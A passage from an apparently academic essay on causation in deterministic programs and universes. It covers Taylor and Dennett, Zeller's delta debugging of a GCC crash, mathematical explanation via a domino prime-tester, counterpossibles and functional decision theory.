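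### The rule for the whole and the rules for the parts

Ismael makes a similar point about a deterministic universe in *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism*. The laws of the whole universe do not specify what would happen if one part moved on its own, just as the rule for the clock whose wheels never move separately does not specify what would happen if one wheel did.

Given the starting conditions, the laws allow only one history, so an intervention on a later event would violate those laws. Ismael concludes that the laws do not cover such interventions, but this does not imply that nothing definite would follow from one. Claims about interventions add information to the laws without contradicting them.

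The gap also appears when we know only which word a program prints for each number. Suppose a second prime-testing program searches downwards, from the square root of n to 2. It prints the same word as the first program for every n. But when it receives 12 it stops at 3, so the success at 3 is the cause and 2 is the unused backup, the reverse of the first program. We therefore could not tell which test caused the output even from a complete table of inputs and outputs.

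One objection is that the programmer who overwrites a value is also part of the universe, and in a deterministic universe the decision to overwrite it had only one possible outcome. Ismael answers that the same event can be a free variable in one model and a consequence of earlier events in a larger one. The two models are compatible, like close and distant views of the same building. We use the smaller model to find out what a decision would lead to, and the larger one to find out what led to the decision. This answer works only as long as there is a larger model to move to, and Pearl accepts that in a model of everything there is nobody left to intervene.

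### Did the beginning of the universe cause everything?

Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, address a related worry about free will. If the state of the universe at its birth settled every later event, it can seem that nobody really causes anything.

Christopher Taylor and the philosopher Daniel Dennett reply that this confuses sufficiency with necessity, which they define using a set of possible worlds similar to ours. A cause was *sufficient* for an effect if the effect happens in every one of these worlds where the cause does, and *necessary* if the cause happens in every one where the effect does. They think that necessity matters more when we call something a cause, whereas determinism is a claim about sufficiency. In their example, as Philosophical Disquisitions' *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism? (Part 2)* (2010) summarises it, the exact state of the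 universe just after the big bang was sufficient for the assassination of John F. Kennedy. But it was not necessary, since Lee Harvey Oswald could still have shot him if that state had been slightly different.

When a program receives the number 91, the complete contents of the computer's memory guarantee that the program will print "composite". Those contents include the colour of the desktop background, but changing it would not change the output. The exact state of the memory was therefore not necessary for the output, but the successful test for divisibility by 7 was.

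Under Pearl's definition, if one variable stands for all of memory, the state of memory is a cause of the output, because some other states, such as those in which the input is 97, would lead to "prime". By the same reasoning, the first state of the universe is a cause of the assassination. An interventionist can accept this uncomfortable result, because one cause does not displace another, and Oswald's shot is still a cause. The claim about the first state is true in the same way as the claim that the pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet, but it is far less informative.

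In Taylor and Dennett's account, what counts as a cause depends on which worlds are in the set. They discuss the philosopher J. L. Austin, who missed a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it in "conditions as they precisely were". Taken literally, this phrase leaves only the actual world in the set, and every fact about the world is then both necessary and sufficient for every other. In the only run we would consider, the test at 5 failed, the desktop was blue and the program printed "composite", so the first two facts would be as necessary for the output as the success at 7. So if we consider only the one possible run, the output still has causes, but we can't distinguish them from everything else that happened earlier.

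Taylor and Dennett therefore require a set that includes worlds with and without the cause, and with and without the effect, but otherwise stays close to ours. They admit this is vague. A reader of the Philosophical Disquisitions summary pointed out that Oswald's shot was not strictly necessary either, since somebody else could have killed Kennedy. The blogger replied that it comes close to being necessary if we keep the set fairly small. Structural models don't require judging which worlds are similar, although the modeller still chooses the variables. Dennett discovered Pearl's book only while finishing *Freedom Evolves* (2003), and wrote there that it opened up "tempting alternative accounts".

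Their main example of possibility without chance is a pair of chess programs that play each other many times. The programs use pseudo-random numbers, which look random but come from a fixed calculation. Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* quotes their point that restarting the computer produces exactly the same series of games. But the games within the series differ, and together they show what each program can do. "This program could have won" can therefore be true of games much like this one, even though this game could have gone only one way.

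Information Philosopher objects that pseudo-random numbers aren't really random. They contain no more information than the calculation that produces them, and a fast enough computer could work out that calculation from the numbers. Quantum events have no such calculation behind them. The objection is a good reason not to use pseudo-random numbers for secret codes, and it matters to whether our universe is deterministic, but it makes no difference to what causes a chess move. We can start the calculation from a different number, see that the program plays a different move, and conclude that the starting number was a cause of the original move.

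Taylor and Dennett also tried to refute the Consequence Argument, which the philosopher Peter van Inwagen made famous. If determinism is true, the remote past and the laws of nature together guarantee everything we do. We have no control over either, so we have no control over what we do. In Taylor and Dennett's version, the argument needs a rule they reject, that anyone with the power to cause one thing has the power to cause whatever that thing guarantees. Betty has the power to make Arthur fall, and his falling guarantees that somebody falls today. But people would fall today whatever Betty did, and their definition requires her action to be necessary for the effect, so she can't cause it to be true that somebody falls today.

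Gustafsson (2020), in *Dennett and Taylor's Alleged Refutation of the Consequence Argument*, replies that the argument doesn't need the rule. It needs only the weaker principle that if you can do something that would make one claim true, and that claim guarantees another, then you can do something that would make the second true. Betty can do something after which it is true that somebody falls today. The weaker principle, together with the premise that nobody can do anything that would make the remote past or the laws different, implies that nobody can act otherwise. Taylor and Dennett, in *Lovers of the Consequence argument*, announced a rebuttal, which they say the journal would not consider because there was no reasonable way to make them anonymous.

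Gustafsson's principle seems right for programs. If I can make the program print "prime" when its input is 91, I can do something after which it has not followed its code. A programmer can do this because the code is not a law of nature. But the Consequence Argument is about what people can do. Even if it succeeds, some events in a deterministic run depend on others, and some do not.

### Delta debugging

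Programmers have long looked for the causes of failures by changing things and running the program again. The computer scientist Andreas Zeller automated this with an algorithm he named delta debugging. It starts with a failing run and a passing run. The difference between them is a cause of the failure, since the program fails with it and works without it, but this difference is usually far too large to be useful. The algorithm makes it smaller by testing mixtures of the two runs.

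Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* defines the *circumstances* of a run as everything that can affect it and that we can change. A *change* turns one set of circumstances into another. The change from the passing run to the failing run breaks up into many small changes, such as adding one character to a file, so we can describe every mixture by listing the small changes it contains. A test of a mixture can pass, fail in the way we are investigating, or do something else, a result Zeller calls *unresolved*.

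```
P = changes in the passing run (at first, none)
F = changes in the failing run (at first, all)

split F − P into n parts (at first, n = 2), then:
1. if P plus one part fails,    it becomes the new F, and n goes back to 2
2. if F minus one part passes,  it becomes the new P, and n goes back to 2
3. if P plus one part passes,   it becomes the new P, and n falls by 1
4. if F minus one part fails,   it becomes the new F, and n falls by 1
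5. otherwise, double n, or stop if each part is already a single change
```

After each step the algorithm splits the remaining difference again. When it stops, the difference is *1-minimal*, meaning that moving any single change from one run to the other no longer gives a passing or failing mixture that would bring the two runs closer together. A 1-minimal difference is not necessarily the smallest possible cause, because moving two changes at once might still narrow it. To be sure of finding the smallest, we would have to test every combination of changes, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra change.

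Suppose a program works on an empty file and crashes on an eight-line file, but only when lines 3 and 6 are both present.

| Test | Lines in the file | Result | Difference that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | works | 5 to 8 |
| 2 | 1 to 6 | crashes | 5 and 6 |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | works | 6 |

The algorithm stops at line 6. The two final runs differ only in that line, and one crashes while the other works. Each test halved the difference, so eight lines took three tests, and a thousand would take about ten. Unresolved results slow the search. In the worst case, which Zeller says never occurs in practice, a thousand changes would take about a million tests.

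Delta debugging is close to Pearl's definition, because each test is an intervention and every mixture leaves the program's own rules unchanged. It is also purely experimental, so nobody has to write down the equations. Running the program shows what would have happened under each intervention.

The experiment can show what made a difference in this run, while reading the code shows only what might make a difference in some run. For example, programmers use a technique called slicing to collect every statement that a value could depend on. *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2002) considers the instruction "if p, multiply x by y". A slice for the final value of x includes p, y and the original x. But if x was 0, it stays 0 whatever p and y are, so neither of them caused its final value.

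### A compiler that crashed

Zeller's main case is a crash in GCC, a widely used compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. Version 2.95.2 crashed when compiling a short function that multiplied the numbers in a list with optimisation turned on, but it worked on an empty file. Delta debugging treated each word and symbol in the function as one change, and counted a test as a failure only if GCC crashed in the same place, through the same sequence of function calls.

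GCC compiled the function's opening line, both alone and with the first few statements, but crashed when the loop was added. The search continued inside the loop and, after 21 tests taking about two seconds, ended at the characters "+1.0" in the expression `z[0] + 1.0`. Deleting only the plus sign or only the number made the syntax invalid, so GCC rejected the file and the test was unresolved.

To find out how this cause in the input led to the crash, Zeller applied the same algorithm to the compiler's memory. He ran GCC on the crashing file and on a copy without "+1.0", and paused both runs at the same point. A tool called HOWCOME then copied some of the differing values from the failing run into the passing one, let that run continue, and recorded whether it crashed.

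Copying values like this often produces nonsense. A pointer, for example, holds the address of something else in memory, and an address from one run is usually meaningless in the other. Zeller therefore compared the two memories as networks of linked objects, so that "insert this element into the list" counted as a single change. Even so, when HOWCOME replaced 436 values at once, GCC stopped with an error reporting that its state was inconsistent. The result was unresolved, so the algorithm tried smaller groups.

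| Point in the run | Differences in memory | Tests | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | name of the input file |
| Middle | 871 | 44 | an extra addition in GCC's internal version of the code |
| Just before the crash | 1,224 | 15 | a pointer that leads back to its own starting point |

At the start only one value differed, so there was nothing to narrow down. GCC stores its internal version of the code as a tree. The last pointer turned part of the tree into a loop, and a function descending the tree kept going round the loop until the compiler crashed. In four other programs, each search also ended with a single difference, after at most 42 tests.

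Zeller was surprised that a program would usually tolerate having its variables overwritten in this way. These experiments are the clearest answer to the puzzle about deterministic programs. The unaltered compiler could not produce, from either file, a GCC run whose memory matches the passing run except for one pointer from the failing run. But such a run still has a definite outcome, which we can observe by running it.

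### The passing run decides what can be a cause

The first weakness Zeller lists is that delta debugging can identify a variable as a cause only if it exists in both runs with different values. It cannot identify anything the runs share, however necessary it was. GCC crashed only with optimisation, but both of Zeller's runs used it, so the search could not have identified optimisation as the cause. If he had compared the crash with a run on the same file without optimisation, that setting would have been the only difference and "+1.0" would have been part of the shared background.

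In another example, the web browser Mozilla crashed when a user printed a certain page. Zeller ran two versions of the algorithm on the responsible line of the page. The first keeps the passing input empty and only shrinks the failing input. It ended with the tag `<SELECT>`; removing any character from it stopped the crash. The second, described above, also builds up the passing input. It ended after only 7 tests with a single character, `<`.

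Both answers are correct. All eight characters of the tag were but-for causes of the crash. The second search ended with a passing input that already contained the other seven, so the bracket was the only remaining difference. Similarly, in the eight-line file, line 6 was no more responsible than line 3. If the first test had used lines 5 to 8, the search would have ended at line 3.

As in Lipton's famine example, the answer depends on the comparison. But in delta debugging, the questioner chooses only the starting comparison. The algorithm then changes the passing run as it goes, so it may end with a comparison that nobody asked about. That final comparison may depend only on which half of a file the algorithm tried first.

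The final comparison can also involve a situation that never arose. Suppose that line 3 and line 6 would each crash the program on their own. The search would start with lines 1 to 4, which crash it, and end at line 3. But a programmer who deleted line 3 from the original file would still see the crash, because line 6 would still be there. Line 3 makes the difference only in a file without line 6. As with the lightning and the match, the older versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition count each line as a cause, while the modified version counts only the two together. Zeller's algorithm does not settle which definition is right.

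### Which cause should the programmer fix?

There were at least three ways to stop GCC from crashing. The user could avoid writing "+1.0", or somebody could stop GCC from creating that addition in its internal code or break the loop in the tree before the function reached it. Zeller says these are causally equivalent, but programmers would not treat them as equivalent, because forbidding users to add 1.0 is not an acceptable way to repair a compiler.

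Programmers want a repair that prevents similar crashes and leaves everything else working, so they usually look for the place where the program's state changed from what they intended to something faulty. The extra addition was intended, since the input contained an addition, but the loop was a fault, since a tree should have no loops. Zeller searched between those two points and narrowed the change down to seven lines of code that run only in the failing case. These lines rewrite (a + b) × c as a × c + b × c. The new expression needs c twice, and the code created the loop by making both places refer to the same object instead of making a second copy. The next version of GCC made a true copy.

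HOWCOME needed a person to say which states were acceptable before it could find those lines. Zeller writes that an algorithm can establish that something was a cause, but that "the fault is in the eye of the beholder". He suggests ways to do without the person, such as looking for code that runs only in failing cases, but regards these as rules of thumb that can mislead. He also leaves open which cause is "best" to show a programmer when the search could have ended with any of several.

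An insight-based account is meant to answer that question. A maintainer of GCC wants to know why it crashed on this file instead of compiling it, as it does other valid files. The faulty copying is a better answer than "+1.0" by most of the standards philosophers have proposed. It is more stable, because the fault would still be there if this user had written a different program. It is also more unifying, because one mistake accounts for every crash in which those lines create a loop, whatever numbers the user was adding. "+1.0", like "scarlet", includes detail that probably made no difference.

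To reach this answer, though, the account has to assume that GCC should compile the file, which comes from the definition of the programming language and the intentions of the language's designers. It also has to assume facts about what would happen to other files if somebody changed those seven lines, and these are facts about interventions. Without them, we could not tell a repair from a change that merely hides this one crash. The answer is also best only for the maintainer. A user who cannot alter GCC and needs the program compiled by the evening learns more from hearing about "+1.0" or the optimisation setting.

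Tehom Blog's *I'd add "explanation" to Taylor and Dennett on causality* (2011) proposes deriving causation from explanation, which might let the account do without interventions. It uses this idea to settle which possible worlds Taylor and Dennett should consider. On this proposal, one thing explains another if it is statistically relevant to it. An explanation is better if the connection is strong, holds in many possible worlds and covers many phenomena, and if nobody has picked the cases to suit it. A good causal model is then a good explanation applied to something that really happened.

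Suppose that GCC wrote "loop created" in a log file every time it created such a loop. In every unaltered run, whatever the input, the message would appear exactly when the loop did, so the two would be equally relevant to the crash. But breaking the loop would prevent the crash, and deleting the message would not. Tehom Blog handles the barometer by considering worlds in which a storm comes and there is no barometer. We could similarly consider a version of GCC that creates loops without logging them. That is a good step, but it is an intervention on the message. If two things always occur together, we have to separate them, at least in imagination, before we can use statistics to distinguish a cause from a by-product.

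### Explaining a classifier's decision

The same choice arises when a program classifies people or pictures and somebody asks for the reason. Suppose a bank's program approves a loan if income plus twice the savings, both in thousands, minus three for each missed payment, comes to at least 50. An applicant with an income of 30, savings of 8 and two missed payments scores 40, and the program refuses. A counterfactual explanation gives changes that would have reversed the decision, such as an income of 40 or savings of 13. A contrastive explanation might compare the applicant with a neighbour who has an income of 32, savings of 15 and two missed payments, and who scored 56. With the neighbour's income, the applicant would score only 42, but with the neighbour's savings the score would be 54, so the savings explain why the program approved the neighbour and not the applicant. Income is a cause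 of the refusal on the first approach but not on the second, although the program and the applicant are the same. Pictures add a further difficulty. If we mix two pictures as Zeller mixed two runs, the result may not look like anything recognisable, and many classifiers will still return one of their usual labels where GCC would have stopped with an error. Without unresolved results to filter out such mixtures, the search can end with a difference that changes the label but would mean nothing to the person who asked.

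## Can a mathematical fact be the cause of what a machine does?

Programmers debug by changing an input, a value in memory or a line of code, but some explanations of what a machine did cite a fact that nobody could change. In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagines a computer made of toppling dominoes that finds the factors of whole numbers. Someone sets it up for the number 641 and pushes the first domino. When the dominoes stop, one particular domino is still standing.

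One explanation is that the domino before it never fell, because of what happened to the ones before that, and so on back to the original layout. A complete explanation of this sort would list every domino and whether it fell. The other explanation is that 641 is prime.

### Deutsch's argument

The physicist David Deutsch reviewed Hofstadter's book in Physics World, under the title *Going loopy over consciousness*. He calls the primality of 641 the most fundamental explanation, which leaves out the order in which the other dominoes fell. Hofstadter used the example to argue that abstract things such as numbers affect small pieces of matter, and Deutsch sees "no escape" from the argument. Deutsch thinks it is arbitrary to assume, as many people do, that an explanation in terms of tiny parts must go deeper than one in terms of patterns or ideas.

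Hofstadter contrasts ordinary, reductionist causation, which he calls "upward causality", with "downward causality" (Congdon, 2025, *Book Review I Am a Strange Loop*). According to Deutsch, Hofstadter abandons the argument for downward causality because he thinks physical law alone determines how matter behaves. Deutsch replies that physical laws can't push anything either. They are predictions and explanations, and we have other explanations too.

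This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only the list of dominoes really explains the result, but it doesn't show that the primality of 641 is a cause. If laws can explain what matter does without pushing it, then some things explain without being causes, and primality may be one of them.

*Megapost about causality*, a blog review of Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's *The Book of Why*, interprets Deutsch as believing in objective, "most fundamental" causes and Pearl as regarding causal models as partly subjective. But in his own verdict on the domino, Deutsch writes about the most fundamental *explanation*. Inferring a cause from that explanation requires the step that defines the insight-based account.

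### Twenty-four causes

The prime-testing program gives the same kind of result as the dominoes. It prints "prime" for 641 after all 24 of its tests fail. If we force any one of those tests to succeed, such as the test at 5, it prints "composite" instead, so each failed test is a but-for cause of the output. We don't have to freeze anything to see this, because there was no backup.

None of the 24 failures explains much by itself. For example, the test at 5 also failed when the input was 91, yet the program printed "composite". All 24 together guarantee that the program prints "prime", and listing them is equivalent to listing every domino.

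Fifteen of these causes are peculiar because the tests involved are unnecessary. Any number divisible by 4 is also divisible by 2, so once the test at 2 had failed, the test at 4 had to fail too. A programmer could delete the tests at 4, 6, 8, 9 and every other composite number, and the program would still print the same word for every input. Yet if we force the test at 4 to succeed, the output changes, so by the but-for test, the failure at 4 is as much a cause as the failure at 2.

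The list of failures also doesn't explain why the second prime-testing program, which searches downwards, prints "prime" for 641 as well. We could list its 24 failures in the opposite order, but two separate lists make the programs' agreement look like a coincidence. Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, makes this point about double pendulums, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. Every double pendulum has at least four positions in which it can stay at rest. We could calculate the forces on two very different ones and find at least four such positions for each, but this would not show why they are alike. A theorem about the shape of the space of possible positions covers both. In the same way, the primality of 641 explains why two working prime-testers agree.

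No intervention can make 641 composite. Someone can enter 640, rewrite the program or knock over the last domino by hand, but 641 will still be prime. Woodward allows interventions that are physically impossible, such as changing the moon's pull, but only if we have a well-grounded theory of what would follow. Ordinary arithmetic provides no such theory, because a composite 641 is a contradiction.

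### Explaining without causing

One response is that the primality of 641 explains the output without causing it. Lange defends this view of a similar case, in which a mother tries to share 23 whole strawberries equally among her three children and fails because 3 does not divide 23. Lange accepts that the number of strawberries was a cause of her failure, since with 24 she would have succeeded. But he argues that the explanation works by showing that she could not have succeeded, not by describing causes. This impossibility is stronger than any that follows from the laws governing particular forces.

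Such an explanation also relies on facts that the question takes for granted. Nobody could cross each of old Königsberg's seven bridges exactly once in a single walk, because of how the bridges connected the banks and islands. If a bridge collapsed during the walk, we would say the attempt didn't count. The question is about that arrangement of bridges, so the answer doesn't have to explain why they stayed up.

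How we explain the dominoes therefore also depends on what we take for granted. The fact that 641 is prime is enough to explain why a *working* prime-tester gave this result. To explain why this collection of dominoes left that one standing, we also have to say how someone laid them out and that none of them fell by accident. The second explanation is causal, although it uses some mathematics.

Lange makes the same distinction in a case from biology that Alan Baker introduced to the debate in *Are There Genuine Mathematical Explanations Of Physical Phenomena?* (2005). Some North American cicadas have life cycles of 13 or 17 years. One proposed reason is that prime cycles rarely coincide with those of predators. A 14-year cicada would meet predators with cycles of 1, 2, 7 and 14 years, but a 13-year cicada meets only those with cycles of 1 and 13. Lange considers this a causal explanation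 of the life cycles because it describes how natural selection favoured them. Only the narrower fact that prime cycles coincide less often with predators' cycles has a distinctively mathematical explanation.

Andersen, in *Causal Modeling and the Efficacy of Action*, traces the difference to how we use a model. An ecologist managing a nature reserve changes the model if it doesn't match the reserve. Someone studying the model itself keeps the model and excludes any reserve that doesn't match it. Whatever follows mathematically from the model must then hold in the remaining reserves.

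Suppose the last domino had fallen for 641. An engineer studying these dominoes would look for the fault, while a person interested only in prime-testers would say that this wasn't a working one. The second person can be certain that every prime-tester leaves the domino standing for 641, but only because they have excluded every machine that doesn't. We can't tell from this whether the machine on the table is a prime-tester.

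Necessity also doesn't determine which fact explains which. *The Narrow Ontic Counterfactual Account of Distinctively Mathematical Explanation* holds that any theory of these explanations must account for their direction. If a prime-tester is working, it outputs "prime" exactly when the number is prime, so each fact guarantees the other. Yet the output doesn't explain why the number is prime, just as the length of a tower's shadow doesn't explain the tower's height.

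If Lange is right, the insight-based definition of a cause is wrong as it stands, because the best explanation of an outcome may not be a cause. A defender could limit the definition to explanations that cite causes, but would then need another account of what causes are.

### Is the best explanation the cause?

The defender could instead say that the primality of 641 *is* a cause, because it explains the output best. This fits Hofstadter's original claim that numbers affect matter and is the most direct application of the insight-based account. But it has the awkward consequence that a cause need not happen at any place or time.

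The account's use of foils creates a more serious problem. If we ask why the domino stood when the input was 641 but fell when it was 640, the answer should cite a difference between the two runs. But 641 was prime during both runs, so its primality is not such a difference. The runs differed in which number someone entered.

"Because 641 is prime" sounds like a complete answer because it combines the claim that someone entered 641, which could have been false, with the claim that 641 is prime, which is necessarily true. The phrase "if the number had not been prime" is ambiguous in the same way, since "the number" can mean whichever number someone entered or 641 itself.

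### Whether the number entered is prime

An interventionist can use the first meaning and treat "whether the number entered is prime" as a variable that is easy to change. Suppose the domino computer receives its numbers in binary, as a row of dominoes that stand for ones and zeros. Since 641 is 1010000001 and 640 is 1010000000, changing one domino before the run changes the input from prime to composite.

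Unlike the different ways of being obese, the different ways of being composite don't matter here, because a working program prints "composite" for every composite number.

This variable also does well by the standard of proportionality, which asks for as much detail as the effect depends on and no more.

| Possible cause of "prime" | Is "prime" guaranteed with it? | Is "composite" guaranteed without it? |
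|---|---|---|
| The test at 5 failed | no, as with 91 | yes |
| The number entered was 641 | yes | no, as with 643 |
| The number entered was prime | yes | yes |
| No test succeeded | yes | yes |

A single failed test is not enough to account for the output, and the fact that the number is 641 is too specific, as "scarlet" was for the pigeon. Proportionality does not distinguish between the two remaining candidates, that the number is prime and that no test succeeded, but interfering with the program does. If we enter 641 and force the test at 7 to succeed, the number is still prime but the output is "composite". The output therefore depends on the number's primality only through the test results, which makes them the closer cause. The number's primality also explains the output of prime-testers that work in a different way.

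On an online forum, the user flannel jesus started a discussion of a version of the domino example in which the input is 7 and the last domino falls if the number is prime. Another contributor, noAxioms, objected to counting the number as part of what happened to the dominoes, arguing that "because the number 7 is prime" requires somebody to have given the input a meaning. This is right about the description. If we read the starting row for 641 from right to left, we get the binary number 1000000101, or 517, which is 11 × 47. The dominoes would behave the same way, but we could no longer say that the last one stood because the number entered was prime.

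The cause does not depend on how anyone interprets the starting rows. Some rows leave the last domino standing and others don't, and "prime" is a short way to describe the first group for people who read binary in the usual direction. Without that word, we would need a long list of rows with no obvious pattern.

The arithmetic still has a place in the interventionist account. We can write the whole program as one equation:

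```
output = "prime" if no whole number from 2 up to the square root of n divides n,
         otherwise "composite"
```

Here the number entered, n, is the cause, and the primality of 641 is the reason the equation gives "prime" when n is 641. Mathematical facts help determine what a mechanism does with each input, but they are not inputs that someone could have set differently. This view keeps most of the appeal of Deutsch's argument, including the point that a domino-by-domino account misses something, without treating a timeless fact as a cause.

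### If 641 had not been prime

Some philosophers want to go further and say what would have happened if 641 itself had been composite. Such a claim is a counterpossible, a counterfactual about something impossible. On Lewis's rule, every counterpossible is true, including both "If 641 had not been prime, the last domino would have fallen" and "If 641 had not been prime, the last domino would have stayed up," so counterpossibles can't identify what made a difference.

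Squaring the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, is impossible. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, compare two claims about what would have happened if the philosopher Thomas Hobbes had done it. The first is that we would have been surprised, and the second is that sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured. Only the first seems true, but Timothy Williamson defends Lewis's verdict that both are, partly because it allows a stronger logic. Daniel Nolan instead adds impossible worlds to the possible ones, and treats every possible world as closer to ours than any impossible world.

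Huang and Wen argue that theories of this type often treat all impossibilities alike. Gold necessarily has atomic number 79, but if it had atomic number 50, we would still expect ordinary logic to apply. They therefore separate worlds that obey classical logic from "anti-logical" worlds, where each sentence is true or false independently of the others. A world where 641 is composite could go in either group. If it is anti-logical, almost nothing follows from 641 being composite. If it obeys classical logic, some other part of arithmetic has to change, and logic alone doesn't determine which. Either way, we can't work out whether the domino falls.

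Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, propose changing the mathematical fact, keeping as much of the rest of mathematics as possible without a contradiction, and then seeing what changes in the physical world. To give 13 the factors 2 and 6, they replace multiplication with a nearly identical operation on which 2 × 6 is 13. They also hold fixed the match between numbers and the lengths of cicadas' life cycles, so a 13-year period now divides into two periods of six. A 13-year cicada would then meet predators with two-year and six-year cycles, and would not have evolved.

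Under this method, some changes to the mathematics make no difference. If 13 had the extra factors 19 and 23, the cicadas would still have evolved 13-year cycles, because ecological limits rule out predators with such long cycles. Baron and colleagues also draw a structural model in which "13 is prime" is a variable like any other. Setting it to "false" changes the cicadas' life cycle, and in the mathematics of these models this is the same kind of step as removing a predator.

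Applying the method to our program shows that the model assumes the program's output would change with the mathematical fact. To make 641 composite, we can change multiplication so that 2 × 320 is 641 instead of 640. Suppose the program checks whether 2 divides a number by subtracting 2 repeatedly and seeing whether anything is left. We have not changed subtraction, so subtracting 2 from 641 320 times still leaves 1. The test at 2 still fails, and the program prints "prime" even though 641 is now composite.

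To get "composite", we have to hold fixed that the program is a correct prime-tester and let its individual steps change, whereas to get "prime" we hold fixed how each step works. We faced a similar choice with Tom's fuse, which he always disconnects before lighting, but there we could settle it by saying which intervention we meant. Here, neither choice corresponds to an intervention anyone could make.

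Baron and colleagues accept that the choice may depend on our interests when several options remain. They say that they assume their counterfactuals are true rather than trying to show it, and they work out what we must hold fixed to get that result. Their work shows how a number's primality could fit into a theory of difference-making, but it cannot settle the matter for someone who doubts that primality made a difference.

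Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, accepts for the sake of argument that some counterpossibles are false, but still finds three problems with using them in explanations. Once we suppose something mathematically impossible, we have no clear way to avoid contradictions. It is sometimes unclear how to trace the consequences of the supposition. And the supposition has none of the explanatory benefits of imagining that Suzy had not thrown her stone.

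The number 641 illustrates the first problem. If 2 × 320 is 641 and 320 is still 2 × 160, then 2 × (2 × 160) is 641 but (2 × 2) × 160 is 640. We can change 4 × 160 as well, but then other products become inconsistent. Baron and colleagues answer that we need to remove only the contradictions that affect the question. Similarly, when we imagine that Suzy kept hold of her stone, we don't work out how her earlier intentions would have differed. This may be enough for cicadas, where we care only about which cycles overlap. It works less well for a prime-tester, because the steps we are asking about are themselves arithmetic.

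### Two calculators

Decision theorists have a practical reason to want a method. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that a rational agent should choose as if setting the output of the mathematical function it computes, not just its own act. They consider an agent who plays a game against an exact psychological twin in another room. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

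An agent who imagines changing only her own act will defect, since that earns her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. But the twin reasons in the same way, so both end up with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend asking instead what would happen if *this reasoning* ended in "cooperate". The twin's reasoning would end the same way, so an agent who follows their advice cooperates and gets $1,000,000.

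Yudkowsky and Soares compare the players to two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both compute 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but both will display 7336 if they work. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both displays *subjunctively depend* on the same function. If the calculators merely happen to be the same colour, their colours have no such dependence, since buying a green one in Paris would not change the colour of the one in Tokyo.

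Our two prime-testing programs are related in the same way. Suppose that both start with the input 641.

| Change | Upward program prints | Downward program prints |
|---|---|---|
| Force the test at 5 to succeed in the upward program only | composite | prime |
| Enter 640 in both programs | composite | composite |
| Suppose that the correct answer for 641 is "composite" | composite | composite |

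Anyone can carry out the first two changes. The third is a logical counterfactual, a supposition about what would follow if a fixed calculation had a different result. The table gives the answer that functional decision theory needs, and that answer assumes both programs would still be correct.

An agent using functional decision theory needs such suppositions all the time. If her function returns "cooperate" for a given input, it does so by logical necessity, so its returning "defect" for that input is as impossible as 641 being composite. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning the main drawback of their theory, although they regard the difficulty as technical, not philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two)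 were false, even if it cannot be false. Baron and colleagues make a similar point about the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the primes are distributed.

These examples are weaker than they look. A mathematician who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true, and asks what would follow if it were false, is considering a possibility they can't rule out. Similarly, a person who doesn't know whether 641 is prime can sensibly say that if it is composite, the program will print "composite". This is a prediction about what the person will see. We can't infer from it what the program would have done if a number we know to be prime had been composite, just as we can't infer the effect of moving a barometer's needle from knowing what weather to expect after a low reading.

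No experiment can settle such questions either. Two programmers who disagree about what would have happened had the test at 7 failed can change the test and run the program. But if they disagree about what would have happened had 641 been composite, they have nothing to run, and each can defend an answer by holding different things fixed. Functional decision theory avoids this problem in simple cases because whoever describes the situation also specifies what depends on what. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes a procedure in which the agent sets the output of its decision function to a hypothetical value and updates every variable that logically depends on it, so the agent's model must already represent those dependences. They are obvious for two copies of the same program, but there is no agreed way to work them out for two programs that are only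 roughly similar.
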